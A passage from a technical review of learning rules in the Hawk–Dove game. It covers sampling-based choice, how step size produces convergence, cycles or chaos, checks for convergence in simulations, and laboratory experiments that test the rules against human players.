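- **Payoff sampling:** the newcomer tries each action a few times, against new opponents each time, and chooses the one with the higher average payoff.

Take payoff sampling with two trials of each action. Counting a fight as its average payoff of −3, the totals in the running example are:

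| Hawks met in two trials | Total from playing Hawk | Total from playing Dove |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −6 | 0 |

The newcomer meets different opponents when testing Hawk and when testing Dove. It chooses Hawk if its Hawk trials met no Hawks, or if they met one and its Dove trials met two. If a share q of the other population plays Hawk, the probability of this is:

(1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q) × q²

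At q = 0.4, the share of newcomers choosing Hawk is 0.36 + 0.077 = 0.437. This is above 0.4 even though both actions have the same expected payoff, so the populations cannot stay at 0.4. They can both stay at 0.42, where the share of newcomers choosing Hawk equals the share already playing it.

Whether they stay there depends on how strongly newcomers respond to changes in the other population. Near 0.42, a small rise in q lowers the share of newcomers choosing Hawk by 0.69 times as much. Differences between the two sides shrink when this response is below 1 and grow when it is above 1, as they do for a pair of smooth fictitious players.

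A few more trials change the result:

| Trials of each action | Hawk share if both populations behave alike | Steepness of response | Where two populations can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.69 | Both at 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.08 | One at 0.26 and the other at 0.66, or all Hawk and all Dove |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.54 | All Hawk and all Dove |
| 5 | 0.42 | 1.07 | All Hawk and all Dove |

With two trials, every starting point with some Hawks and some Doves in each population leads to 0.42. Arigapudi and Heller (2025) developed the payoff-sampling part of the work in *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics* and concluded that such trials often lead to stable mixing.

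The usual outcome, in which one population plays Hawk and the other plays Dove, breaks down when newcomers try each action twice and adopt the one with the higher total payoff. If a small share ε of each population plays the rare action, a newcomer to the Hawk population has a chance of about 2ε of meeting one of the other population's rare Hawks during its two Hawk trials. Its Hawk trials then total −3 + 4 = 1 and its Dove trials total 4, so it becomes a Dove. A newcomer to the Dove population has the same chance of meeting a rare Dove during its Hawk trials. Those trials then also total 1, but its Dove trials total 0, so it becomes a Hawk. In each population, a share of about 2ε of newcomers therefore adopts the rare action, compared with ε of existing members, so the rare actions spread as newcomers replace old members.

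With three trials, a newcomer to the Dove population that meets only one Dove gets −3 − 3 + 4 = −2 from playing Hawk. Because this is less than 0, it remains a Dove, and the chain breaks.

In general, complete specialisation is unstable if the product of two sums, one for each population, is above 1, and stable if it is below 1. Each sum includes only the newcomers whose samples are small enough for a single surprise to change their choice, and adds up their share at each sample size multiplied by that size. In the example, the product is 2 × 2 = 4 with two trials and 3 × 0 = 0 with three.

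Observing actions is much less likely to produce mixing than sampling payoffs. Arigapudi and colleagues proved that if every newcomer observes the same number of opponents, two or more, the populations always specialise. A newcomer who sees one Hawk and one Dove estimates q at 0.5 and, because this is above 0.4, plays Dove whichever population it belongs to. Under payoff sampling, the two actions face different opponents, so Hawk can look better simply because it happened to meet more Doves.

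Action sampling can still produce mixing if newcomers differ in how many opponents they observe. With V/C = 0.25, suppose 75% of newcomers observe one opponent and 25% observe two. The product is 0.75 × 1.25 = 0.94, which is below 1, so specialisation is stable. If the better-informed 25% observe three opponents instead, the product rises to 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, which is above 1, and both populations end up mixing. The extra observation makes specialisation unstable because people who see three opponents are more likely to notice a rare action, and their sample is still small enough for it to change their choice. When V/C is between one third and two thirds, as in the running example, no combination of sample sizes makes specialisation unstable.

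A mixed state can be stable alongside the specialised ones. With V/C = 0.95, if 30% of newcomers observe two opponents and 70% observe fifty, about 88% of starting points lead to equal mixing. At that state, nearly all the well-informed newcomers make the same choice, and they still do so after a small disturbance. Only the poorly informed minority responds, and its response is too weak to make the populations diverge.

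Arigapudi and colleagues checked 360 combinations of V/C and sample sizes numerically for each kind of sampling. Under action sampling, 90% of combinations led to specialisation and 10% to equal mixing. Under payoff sampling, about half led to specialisation and about 40% to equal mixing, mostly with high values of V/C. The remaining tenth had unequal mixtures or more than one likely outcome.

Stable mixing is fairer than specialisation but yields a lower average payoff. When both populations play Hawk with probability 0.42, everyone averages about 1.1, compared with 2 under specialisation. None of this matters much within a single large population, where sampling leads to a mixture anyway and only shifts it somewhat from V/C.

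### Matching the rule to the situation

According to the review *Learning and Equilibrium*, simple rules do well in simple environments, while larger and more complex environments require more complex rules. For Hawk–Dove, the main considerations are what the individual can see and how often it meets the same opponents:

| Situation | Suitable rule | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Many opponents, visible actions, known V/C | Smooth fictitious play with a high λ and slow forgetting | A quick approach to a point near V/C |
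| Many opponents, only own payoffs known | Cross's or Harley's rule with some continued experimentation | A similar average after many more contests |
| One regular opponent of equal strength | Either kind, with an initial leaning towards Hawk | Usually one Hawk and one Dove |
| A small, stable group | Either kind, with the resource valued above its true worth | A better chance of becoming one of the Hawks |
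| Opponents of clearly different strength | A rule that estimates the chance of winning | The stronger animal usually dominates |

The bias towards Hawk helps only against opponents who yield. If both players are equally stubborn, they fight at an average loss of 3 each until one yields.

An individual that sees its opponents' actions but does not know V and C can combine the two approaches. It can count how often opponents play Hawk (q) and learn the payoff of each combination of actions from its own contests. Peaceful outcomes are easy to learn because their payoffs hardly vary. The average payoff of a fight is harder to learn because each fight brings either 4 or −10, and it takes about 50 fights to estimate the average of −3 to within about 1. An estimate of −2 would lead the individual to play Hawk whenever q is below 0.5, and an estimate of −4 only when q is below 0.33. If fights are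 too rare or too dangerous to provide that many observations, an inherited sense of how harmful they are helps more than a better learning rule.

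## Setting the step size: convergence, cycles and chaos

Under the replicator equation, the share of Hawks in any large population that contains both Hawks and Doves converges to V/C. The equation assumes continuous change, but learners adjust in rounds. If they all respond strongly to the same payoff gap at once, they can push the share past V/C, respond just as strongly to the overshoot, and never settle.

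To isolate this effect, suppose that everyone in one large population knows the true payoff gap and starts with the same probability of playing Hawk. Then x is both each individual's probability and the population's share of Hawks.

### Three rules with the same continuous limit

*On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three rules, one each from biology, economics and computer science, that all approach the replicator equation as the step size θ shrinks.

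Under fitness-proportional growth, Hawks and Doves reproduce at rates that depend on their average payoffs, π_H and π_D. In each generation Hawks multiply by F_H = 1 + θ(K + π_H) and Doves by F_D = 1 + θ(K + π_D), where K is a baseline that everyone receives. The new share of Hawks is:

new x = xF_H/(xF_H + (1 − x)F_D)

Growth factors cannot be negative. In the running example, Hawk's average payoff falls to −3 when everyone plays Hawk, so θ must stay below 1/3 if there is no baseline. With a baseline of K = 3, any θ is allowed.

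Proportional imitation is the copying rule from the first section, with switching proportional to the payoff difference. It gives the replicator step itself:

new x = x + θx(1 − x) × (C/2)(V/C − x)

Exponential weights is a standard learning algorithm in computer science. It multiplies the odds of playing Hawk by exp(θ × payoff gap), which adds exactly θ times the gap to the log-odds:

new x = x/(x + (1 − x)exp(−θ × payoff gap))

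The three rules give nearly the same results when θ is small, but very different results when θ = 2. In a single round starting from x = 0.1, where the payoff gap is 1.5, fitness-proportional growth with K = 3 moves the population to 0.125, proportional imitation to 0.37, and exponential weights to 0.69.

### How large a step is too large

Suppose x is a small distance d above V/C. The payoff gap is then −(C/2)d, and x(1 − x) is close to (V/C)(1 − V/C). Proportional imitation therefore changes x by about −θ(C/2)(V/C)(1 − V/C)d. Exponential weights changes the log-odds by −θ(C/2)d, and a small change in log-odds moves x by x(1 − x) times as much, so the result is the same. Under both rules, one round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by the slope:

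slope = 1 − θ(C/2)(V/C)(1 − V/C) = 1 − 1.2θ in the running example

If the slope is between 0 and 1, x approaches 0.4 from one side. If it is between −1 and 0, x overshoots but lands closer than before. Below −1, each overshoot is larger than the last. The equilibrium is therefore stable up to:

θ = 4C/[V(C − V)] = 1.67

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos state the threshold as 2 divided by the product of two gains, scaled to add up to 1. One is the gain from being the only Hawk among Doves, and the other is the gain from being the only Dove among Hawks. In Hawk–Dove these are V/2 and (C − V)/2, which add up to C/2. In the running example they are 2 and 3, and dividing each by their sum of 5 gives 0.4 and 0.6. The threshold on this scale is therefore 2/(0.4 × 0.6) = 8.33. Their step size equals 5θ, so the threshold is again θ = 1.67.

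The table follows the rules from x = 0.1:

| Round | Exponential weights, θ = 0.5 | Exponential weights, θ = 2 | Proportional imitation, θ = 2 | Fitness-proportional growth, θ = 2, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.691 | 0.370 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.109 | 0.440 | 0.152 |
| 3 | 0.347 | 0.692 | 0.342 | 0.182 |
| 4 | 0.377 | 0.108 | 0.473 | 0.213 |
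| 5 | 0.391 | 0.692 | 0.291 | 0.242 |
| 6 | 0.396 | 0.108 | 0.516 | 0.270 |
| Long run | 0.400 | 0.108 and 0.692 in turn | 0.212 and 0.526 in turn | 0.400 |

With θ = 0.5 the slope is 0.4, so once x is close to 0.4, each round removes 60% of the remaining distance. With θ = 2 the slope is −1.4 for both exponential weights and imitation. Exponential weights reaches its cycle almost at once, but imitation first comes within 0.03 of the equilibrium before its swings grow to a fixed size.

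A step of 1.67 is large compared with the θ = 0.1 in earlier examples, but the effect of θ depends on the size of the payoffs. If V and C are both 20 times as large, a population with θ = 0.1 behaves exactly like one with θ = 2 in the original contest. Similarly, changing the units of the payoffs from dollars to cents means dividing θ by 100 to keep the same behaviour.

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, found this effect among commuters who choose between two roads by exponential weights. More traffic increases travel time on both roads, which has the same effect as a larger step size. For any fixed step size, however small, the commuters no longer converge once traffic exceeds some level. When one road is too crowded, they all shift towards the other at once and overcrowd it.

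A population is least stable when its members are identical and all update together. If a random half updates in each round, the average moves about half as far, and the stability threshold roughly doubles. Variation between individuals also raises the threshold. Under exponential weights, the average responds to a change in log-odds in proportion to the average of p(1 − p). This is 0.24 when everyone is at 0.4, but 0.20 when half are at 0.2 and half at 0.6, which raises the threshold from 1.67 to 2.

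### Why fitness-proportional growth never overshoots

For fitness-proportional growth, the slope at V/C in the running example is:

slope = 1 − 1.2θ/[1 + θ(1.2 + K)]

With K = 0 this is 1/(1 + 1.2θ), which matches Falniowski and Mertikopoulos's result. With K = 3 it falls from 1 towards 0.71 as θ grows. It never becomes negative, so a population near the equilibrium cannot overshoot it.

The same is true far from the equilibrium. Write the new odds of Hawk as a ratio:

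new odds = [F_H/(1 − x)]/[F_D/x]

Each growth factor is an average over opponents, so F_H is (1 − x) times a Hawk's growth factor against Doves plus x times its growth factor against Hawks. Dividing F_H by 1 − x makes the first term constant, and the second term cannot fall as x rises. By the same reasoning, F_D/x cannot rise with x. A population that starts a round with more Hawks therefore always ends it with more Hawks. A population at 0.4 stays there, so one that starts below 0.4 must also finish below it. Hawk has a higher payoff than Dove below 0.4, so x also rises every round and converges to 0.4.

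The argument works for any θ, provided no growth factor is negative. A larger θ makes both groups grow faster, but it changes the share of Hawks only through the ratio of their growth factors. At x = 0.1 and K = 3, that ratio never exceeds 1.31, however large θ is. Under exponential weights, the odds of Hawk in the same population rise by a factor of 4.5 at θ = 1 and 20 at θ = 2.

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) proved a similar result for any number of players choosing between options that become more costly as more players use them. If each player multiplies an option's probability by a linear function of its cost, play converges at any constant step size that keeps the multipliers positive. If the multiplier is exponential, play can cycle or become chaotic even with two players. Computer scientists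 had often treated the linear and exponential versions as interchangeable.

### How far imitators can overshoot

Proportional imitation has an upper limit on θ, because the share of Hawks must stay between 0 and 1. In the running example this limit is 2.22, so the equilibrium is unstable only for θ between 1.67 and 2.22. The limit of 1/3 given earlier was for one individual whose opponents could have any probability of playing Hawk.

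Falniowski and Mertikopoulos show that when V/C is below one third or above two thirds, the largest permitted step size is below the threshold for instability, so imitation converges at every permitted step size. For example, with V = 2 and C = 10, the largest permitted θ is 1.25, and instability requires θ above 2.5.

Imitators who observe only one companion per round cannot overshoot. In a population of nearly all Hawks, a Hawk that sees a Dove switches with probability 3θ. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, θ can be at most 1/3, which is below the value of about 0.79 at which the rule starts to overshoot. Cycles therefore require individuals to observe several companions before anyone's payoffs change, for example by comparing actions daily but learning about payoffs only once a month.

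Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, fixed θ at 1 in the same equation and varied the payoffs. Each player gets 1 when both cooperate (play Dove) and 0 when both defect (play Hawk). A player gets T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. Adding 3 to every payoff in the running example and dividing the result by 5 gives T = 1.4 and S = 0.6. Their step of θ = 1 then corresponds to θ = 0.2 with the example's original payoffs.

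Most earlier studies kept T between 0 and 2 and S between −1 and 1. Vilone and colleagues found only fixed points in that range. Further out, in the region where the game is Hawk–Dove, they found cycles of two and four rounds and then chaos, with x staying between 0 and 1 throughout. They suggest that others may have missed the cycles and chaos because they never looked outside the usual range.

*Periodic Orbit can be Evolutionarily Stable* (Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty, 2021) gives a stability condition for this equation that explains the result. The mixed equilibrium is stable as long as S(T − 1)/(S + T − 1) is below 2. For Hawk–Dove games in the usual range, this quantity never exceeds 0.5, so the slope is never below 0.5. If T and S are equal, the equilibrium stays stable until they reach about 4.6.

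Vilone and colleagues also added a little noise to the equation. Noise blurs the finest structure first, and as it increases, only shorter cycles remain recognisable. Real populations always have some noise, so a long cycle in one would be hard to tell apart from chaos.

### From cycles to chaos

Under exponential weights, the equilibrium in the running example becomes unstable when θ passes 1.67, and a two-round cycle appears. At about 2.74 this cycle also becomes unstable, and a four-round cycle replaces it. As θ rises further, longer cycles and irregular behaviour follow.

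In 1975, the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke gave a widely used definition of chaos. A rule is Li–Yorke chaotic if there is an uncountable set of starting points such that any two populations starting at different points in the set repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then move apart again. Li and Yorke proved that if a continuous rule on an interval has a three-round cycle, it is chaotic in this sense and has cycles of every other length.

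A starting point from which x is higher after one round but lower after three is enough to show chaos, without finding the three-round cycle itself. With θ = 6, a population at 0.25 goes to 0.968, then to about 0.000001, then to 0.164. Since 0.164 is below 0.25 and 0.968 is above it, exponential weights with this step size is Li–Yorke chaotic.

The general theorem for exponential weights has three parts:

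- Up to the threshold, every population with both Hawks and Doves converges to V/C.
- If V/C is not 1/2, there is some larger θ above which the rule has cycles of every length and is Li–Yorke chaotic.
- If V/C is exactly 1/2, there is no chaos at any θ. Above the threshold, almost every population settles into a two-round cycle between one value and 1 minus that value.

With V = 5 and C = 10, the two-round cycle begins at θ = 1.6. As θ grows, the cycle's two values approach 0 and 1, so nearly everyone plays Dove in one round and Hawk in the next. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos proved that proportional imitation, by contrast, becomes chaotic in this contest close to its largest permitted step whenever V/C is between about 0.444 and 0.556. Their proof does not cover the running example.

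In *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons*, Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024) proved that for every game like Hawk–Dove, whatever the value of V/C, there is a rule for comparing payoffs and a step size that together produce chaos. This holds whether individuals copy others or consider both actions directly. The rules in their proof are somewhat artificial, because they can make an individual less likely to switch when the payoff difference is larger.

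They therefore also studied a more natural rule, proportional imitation with one step size for switching to Hawk and another for switching to Dove. In the running example, the largest steps that keep x between 0 and 1 are 5 for switches to Hawk and 2.22 for switches to Dove. As both steps grow in proportion towards these limits, the population's behaviour changes from convergence to cycles and then to chaos. Chaos can therefore arise in the running example without exponential weights, but only if individuals respond very strongly to payoff differences.

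A population can behave regularly even when its updating rule is Li–Yorke chaotic, because the set of starting points in the definition can be so small that a random start has no chance of landing in it. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026) show in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* that if V/C is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and θ is large enough, almost every starting point under exponential weights leads to a cycle of n rounds. In the running example V/C is 0.4, or 2/5, so almost every population ends up in a five-round cycle in which nearly everyone plays Dove, Dove, Hawk, Dove and Hawk in turn. The rule is still Li–Yorke chaotic at that step size.

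### How an average can hide the failure

With θ = 2, x alternates under exponential weights between 0.108 and 0.692, which average exactly V/C = 0.4. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2018) proved in *Family of Chaotic Maps from Game Theory* that, under exponential weights, the average of x over time converges to V/C for every θ and every starting point strictly between 0 and 1, even when x itself is chaotic.

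The proof is short. Each round adds θ times the payoff gap to the log-odds of Hawk, so after n rounds:

total change in log-odds = θ(C/2) × n × (V/C − average x)

Chotibut and colleagues show that x eventually stays at least a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, so the total change in log-odds is bounded. The average of x therefore converges to V/C as n grows.

A researcher who records only how often a population plays Hawk would conclude that it had reached equilibrium. Its payoffs would show otherwise. The mean payoff in a round is V/2 − (C/2)x², and the average of x² equals the square of the average plus the variance. When the average of x is V/C, it follows that:

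average payoff = equilibrium payoff − (C/2) × variance of x

In the two-round cycle at θ = 2, x is always 0.292 above or below its average. The variance is 0.085, so the loss is 5 × 0.085 = 0.43 and the average payoff is 0.77 instead of 1.2. In the five-round cycle at very large θ, the variance approaches 0.24 and the average payoff approaches 0, the same as for two synchronised players using fictitious play.

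The loss also measures how much an individual could gain by ignoring its experience. The payoffs to Hawk and Dove are both linear in x, so an individual that always plays Hawk or always plays Dove earns an average of 1.2 per contest against a population whose x averages 0.4. Members of the cycling population earn 0.77 because they are most likely to play Hawk when everyone else is too. Computer scientists call the difference regret. Chotibut and colleagues derived the same formula for commuters, whose regret is proportional to the variance of traffic on each road.

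Under proportional imitation, the time average does reveal a problem. In the cycle at θ = 2, x alternates between 0.212 and 0.526 and averages 0.369 instead of the equilibrium value of 0.4. Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty show that in any cycle under this rule, the payoff gap still averages zero, but only if each round is weighted by x(1 − x), which here is 0.167 in the low round and 0.249 in the high one. The population therefore responds less to a given gap in the low round, so x has to be further from 0.4 there for the two steps to cancel.

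The mean payoff in this cycle is 1.196, almost the same as the equilibrium payoff of 1.2. Variation in x lowers the mean payoff by 0.123, but playing Hawk less often on average raises it by 0.119. Comparing the mean payoff with its equilibrium value would therefore not reveal that the share of Hawks swings by more than 0.3.

Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty argue that such a cycle can count as evolutionarily stable. If payoffs are weighted by the probability that two random members of the population use different actions, 2x(1 − x), a stable cycle passes a version of the ESS test. The weighting describes how the equation behaves, but an individual's success depends on its actual payoffs. In the cycle above, a rare individual that always plays Hawk averages 1.42, compared with 1.20 for the rest of the population. Such Hawks would spread and disrupt the cycle, so it is not evolutionarily stable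 in the ordinary sense.

### Checking that a rule has converged

The table compares four long-run outcomes in the running example:

| Outcome | Average x | Mean payoff | Earned by always playing Hawk | Earned by always playing Dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.400 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Exponential weights, θ = 2 | 0.400 | 0.77 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Exponential weights, very large θ | 0.400 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
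| Proportional imitation, θ = 2 | 0.369 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 1.26 |

It is best to begin by plotting x for every round, because neither the average of x nor the mean payoff detects every failure. A running average flattens a cycle into a straight line. Recording only every second round is also misleading, because the cycle at θ = 2 then looks like steady convergence to 0.108 or 0.692. The average of (x − V/C)² over the later rounds detects both kinds of failure. It is 0.085 for the exponential-weights cycle and 0.026 for the imitation cycle, and it approaches zero if the population converges.

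In a simulation with a limited number of individuals, the share playing Hawk varies partly because individuals choose actions at random. If 200 individuals each play Hawk with probability 0.4, this share has a standard deviation of about 0.035. Plotting the average probability instead of the observed share removes the variation due to random choice.

The next check is to halve θ and run the simulation for twice as many rounds. If the original step was small enough, the population follows about the same path at half the speed; otherwise, its behaviour changes. In the running example, halving θ from 2 to 1 changes the slope from −1.4 to −0.2 and eliminates both cycles. Palaiopanos and colleagues describe repeated halving as a standard remedy when using exponential weights. A smaller step also delays chance lock-in when individuals learn from their own payoffs.

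A step that shrinks over time will eventually fall below the threshold, but this can take many rounds. If θ starts at 20 and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, it reaches 1.67 only after 144 rounds. Raising V and C tenfold would increase that to 14,400 rounds. Until then, the population may cycle or behave chaotically, which lowers its members' average payoff.

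It is also important to vary the starting point. A population that starts at exactly 0.4 stays there at any θ, so a test that begins at equilibrium can't show whether other populations would converge to it. Different starting points can also lead to different long-run behaviour under the same rule. In an example from the 2026 work by Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, corresponding to V/C = 0.3868 and θ = 5.2 with C = 10, some populations settle into a four-round cycle and others into a six-round cycle. The average of x is the same in both cycles, but its variance, and therefore the mean payoff, may differ. In one case from the 2024 work on comparison rules, with V/C = 0.25, some populations converge to the equilibrium while others behave chaotically.

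The last check is to compare the mean payoff with its equilibrium value, 1.2 in the running example, and with what each fixed action would have earned against the same population. At equilibrium, both fixed actions earn the same as the rule. A mean payoff below 1.2 when x averages 0.4 is a sign of cycles or chaos. A population that plays Hawk too rarely earns more than 1.2, so a mean payoff above 1.2 isn't a sign of success.

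Noise in smooth fictitious play, an aspiration level, or residuals in Harley's rule can each make x settle at a steady value other than 0.4. The step size θ does not cause this shift, so reducing θ will not correct it.

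## Checking the rules against people and animals

Researchers who study people and animals see only choices and outcomes, and must infer the updating rule from them, whereas in a simulation the rule is known. Laboratory games make inference easier because the experimenter sets V and C and decides who meets whom.

### Hawk–Dove in continuous time

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, ran seven sessions with 12 students each and one with 10. Hawk earned 0 against Hawk and 15 against Dove, while Dove earned 3 against Hawk and 9 against Dove. These are the payoffs of a contest with V = 12 and C = 18, plus 3 points for each player, so in the mixed equilibrium players choose Hawk with probability 2/3. Students saw the actions labelled A and B on screen.

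Each session had 20 periods of two minutes. Players could switch action whenever they liked, and their earnings accumulated second by second. In the one-population treatment, each player faced the average behaviour of everyone else in the session. In the two-population treatment, each faced only the members of the other half. The treatment changed after ten periods without any announcement, and half the sessions had the reverse order. The table compares the predictions with the levels that a fitted trend gives for the end of a period:

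| | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk share, predicted** | 67% | 50% |
| **Hawk share, observed** | 69% | 58% |
| **Difference between the two halves, predicted** | 21 points, by chance | 100 points |
| **Difference between the two halves, observed** | 23 points | 60 points |
| **Earnings as a share of the maximum, predicted** | 56% | 100% |
| **Earnings as a share of the maximum, observed** | 55% | 77% |

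With one population, play reached the mixed equilibrium within seconds and stayed close to it. With two, one half moved steadily toward Hawk and the other toward Dove. After two minutes, typically one member of the Hawk half was still playing Dove, and one or two members of the Dove half were playing Hawk.

The incentives help to explain the difference. Under full separation, a Hawk would lose 6 points by switching and a Dove would lose 3. The Hawk half came closer to the prediction. With one population of 12, the only stable division is eight Hawks and four Doves, where a Hawk would lose only 0.27 points by switching and a Dove 0.55. Oprea and colleagues found that about 60% of players were using the better-paid action at any moment in the one-population treatment, compared with about 80% by the end of the two-population treatment.

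The group average came from a mix of specialists and frequent switchers, not from every individual playing Hawk with probability 2/3. Among players who favoured Hawk, half played it at least 80% of the time in the last one-population periods, and about two thirds did so in the last two-population periods. Players who favoured Dove were less consistent, and with one population their median time in Dove was below 65%.

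The computer chose everyone's starting action at random, which allowed a closer test of the replicator equation. For two populations, the equation predicts that whichever half starts with more Hawks becomes the Hawk half. A broader class of rules, which assume only that the action with the higher payoff spreads, guarantees this only if the share of Hawks starts above 2/3 in one half and below 2/3 in the other.

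The results favour the broader class. When the random start put the halves on opposite sides of 2/3 and contradicted the previous period's outcome, the roles reversed in 11 of 20 periods. When the start contradicted the previous outcome but put both halves on the same side, the roles reversed in only 1 of 11 periods. The samples are small, but they also suggest that players still remembered their earlier roles after their actions were reset.

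Hawk play also rose sharply at the start of later two-population periods before falling back. Oprea and colleagues suggest that the two sides were briefly pursuing a vendetta. None of the simple learning rules accounts for a player's wish to harm the other side.

Earlier experiments, in which everyone chose at the same time in separate rounds, gave much weaker results. Oprea and colleagues describe a 1996 study by Daniel Friedman with 10 to 16 rounds per game. Two-population groups stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81% of cases and came within one player of full separation in only 14%. The games were too short to show whether mixing was stable or the populations were only beginning to split.

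### Varying who meets whom

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, used the same payoffs to study cases between these two extremes. Their 144 participants played in six sessions, each with two groups of 12. A fraction κ of each player's payoff came from the other group and the rest from the player's own group. Each session used six values of κ for 210 seconds each, and the order differed between sessions.

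The replicator equation predicts mixing in both groups when κ is below 1/2, and full separation when it is above 2/3. Between these values, one group should play only Hawk while the other mixes. At κ = 0.6, a member of the mixing group faces a Hawk share of 0.6 + 0.4y, where y is the Hawk share in its own group. This equals 2/3 when y = 1/6, so the predicted difference between the groups is 83 percentage points.

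| κ | Predicted difference in Hawk share | Observed in the last minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 13 points |
| 0.6 | 83 points | 31, 37 and 65 points in three sessions, about 15 in the others |
| 0.8 | 100 points | 70 to 95 points in five sessions, 45 in the other |
| 1 | 100 points | 93 points on average |

In every session, the groups separated more at κ = 0.6 than at 0.4, and more again at 0.8. The prediction may still be right even though the groups separated less than predicted at 0.6. Near the mixed equilibrium, differences between the groups grow only one fifth as fast at 0.6 as at 1, so some groups may not have had enough time to separate fully.

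At κ = 1, the Hawk groups played Hawk almost exclusively, but up to nearly 20% of the Dove groups also played Hawk. Benndorf and colleagues think these players were trying to push play towards the equilibrium that favoured their own group. At κ = 0.8, the two groups sometimes exchanged roles several times. A player who tries to shift the equilibrium accepts a lower payoff now to change what opponents do later, whereas the standard learning rules respond only to current or past payoffs.

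Hawk play was also somewhat below 2/3 in the treatments where both groups should mix. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez show that noisy responses, which pull the probability of Hawk towards one half, can explain both this lower rate and the incomplete separation. However, Oprea and colleagues' one-population groups ended slightly above 2/3, so the bias is not consistent across the two experiments.

Caution could also lower the Hawk rate, because Hawk's payoffs range from 0 to 15 and Dove's only from 3 to 9. Repeating the experiment with V/C = 0.4 would separate the two explanations, because noise would then push the Hawk rate above the equilibrium and caution would push it below.

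Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) extended the approach to 48 combinations of games within and between groups. The replicator predictions again largely held, with some systematic deviations.

Arigapudi and colleagues point out that the conditions in these experiments favoured payoff-following rules, because players could see how the whole opposing population was behaving. Even with such information, people do not always follow payoffs. In a 2019 experiment by Daniel Stephenson on a different game, 10% to 20% of participants switched from a better-performing strategy to a worse one. Arigapudi and colleagues propose a Hawk–Dove experiment in which each player sees only the opponent it has just met. If people decide from small samples, two populations in that experiment should keep mixing Hawk and Dove when V/C is high, instead of separating.

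### Fitting learning models to people's choices

The continuous-time experiments tested where populations end up. Other studies fit learning models to sequences of choices, usually in games whose only equilibrium is mixed. Hawk–Dove also has two pure equilibria, so these studies provide evidence about how people process payoffs, but not about how a pair settles into one Hawk and one Dove.

A model with adjustable parameters can fit old data well and still predict new data badly. Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, checked both fit and prediction. They gathered every experiment they could find that ran at least 100 rounds of a game with a unique mixed equilibrium, and added a new one. To test prediction, they simulated each experiment using parameters estimated from the others. A reinforcement rule with a single parameter described behaviour better than equilibrium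 did, and adding forgetting improved its predictions. This is good evidence that people learn gradually, but weaker evidence that they learn by reinforcement specifically. Sarin and Vahid later reported that a different one-parameter rule, in which players track the payoff they expect from each action, explained behaviour in such games better.

Camerer and Ho (1997), in *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning*, fitted their hybrid model to part of each of three data sets and used it to predict the rest. Reinforcement models often fitted the first part better than belief-based models did, but predicted the rest less accurately. The hybrid usually beat both, although belief-based models sometimes did better. The estimated weight on foregone payoffs, δ, was generally around 0.5.

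Researchers can also bias a comparison by their choice of games. In *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations* (2007), Erev, Roth and colleagues avoided this by drawing 40 games at random from those in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the only equilibrium is mixed. Fixed pairs played 500 rounds of a single game. The researchers tested whether parameters estimated from one set of games predicted behaviour in another.

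Erev and colleagues scored each model by the number of pairs whose average play in a game would predict a new pair's play as well as the model did. Over the first 100 rounds, the best reinforcement models scored about 37 pairs and equilibrium scored less than one. Over the last 100, equilibrium scored between one and two pairs and all the other models scored more than ten, but a variant of fictitious play now scored higher than reinforcement. Which model predicts better therefore depends partly on how experienced the players are.

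Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012), in *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, found that it also depends on what the model has to predict. They used data from 864 students who played one of 12 games for 200 rounds, with random opponents from a group of eight. One test simulated whole groups and compared their average behaviour with the students'. The other gave each model a student's actual history and asked it to predict the next choice:

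| Model | Parameter fitted to the data | Group averages | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse matching | None | Best | Second |
| Action sampling | Sample size | Second | Fourth |
| Reinforcement | None | Poor | Third |
| Self-tuning version of Camerer and Ho's model | Sensitivity to payoffs | Poor | Best |

The self-tuning model predicted next choices best, but its simulated players chose both actions about equally often in every game. In one game, students in one role chose a particular action 8% of the time, while the simulated players chose it 50% of the time. When the model predicts a student's next choice, the student's real history corrects it every round, whereas in a simulation its errors become part of the history it learns from.

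Chmura and colleagues fitted the parameters to the same data they were explaining, so neither of their tests measured how well the models predict new data. The best sample size was 12 for group averages and 6 for individual choices, so it is hard to interpret either as the number of past rounds people consult. But the self-tuning model still ranked first for individual choices in a version with no fitted parameter.

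Students repeated their previous choice 74% of the time, but a rule that always predicted repetition scored slightly worse than guessing, because the scoring heavily penalises confident mistakes. Only impulse matching and the self-tuning model, which both take foregone payoffs into account, predicted individual choices better than each action's overall frequency did.

Impulse matching, the most successful model of group averages, would predict play in Hawk–Dove poorly. After each round, the player receives an impulse towards the action that would have given a higher payoff against that opponent, and then chooses each action with probability proportional to its accumulated impulses. The model also counts losses double, measuring them from the payoff a player can guarantee.

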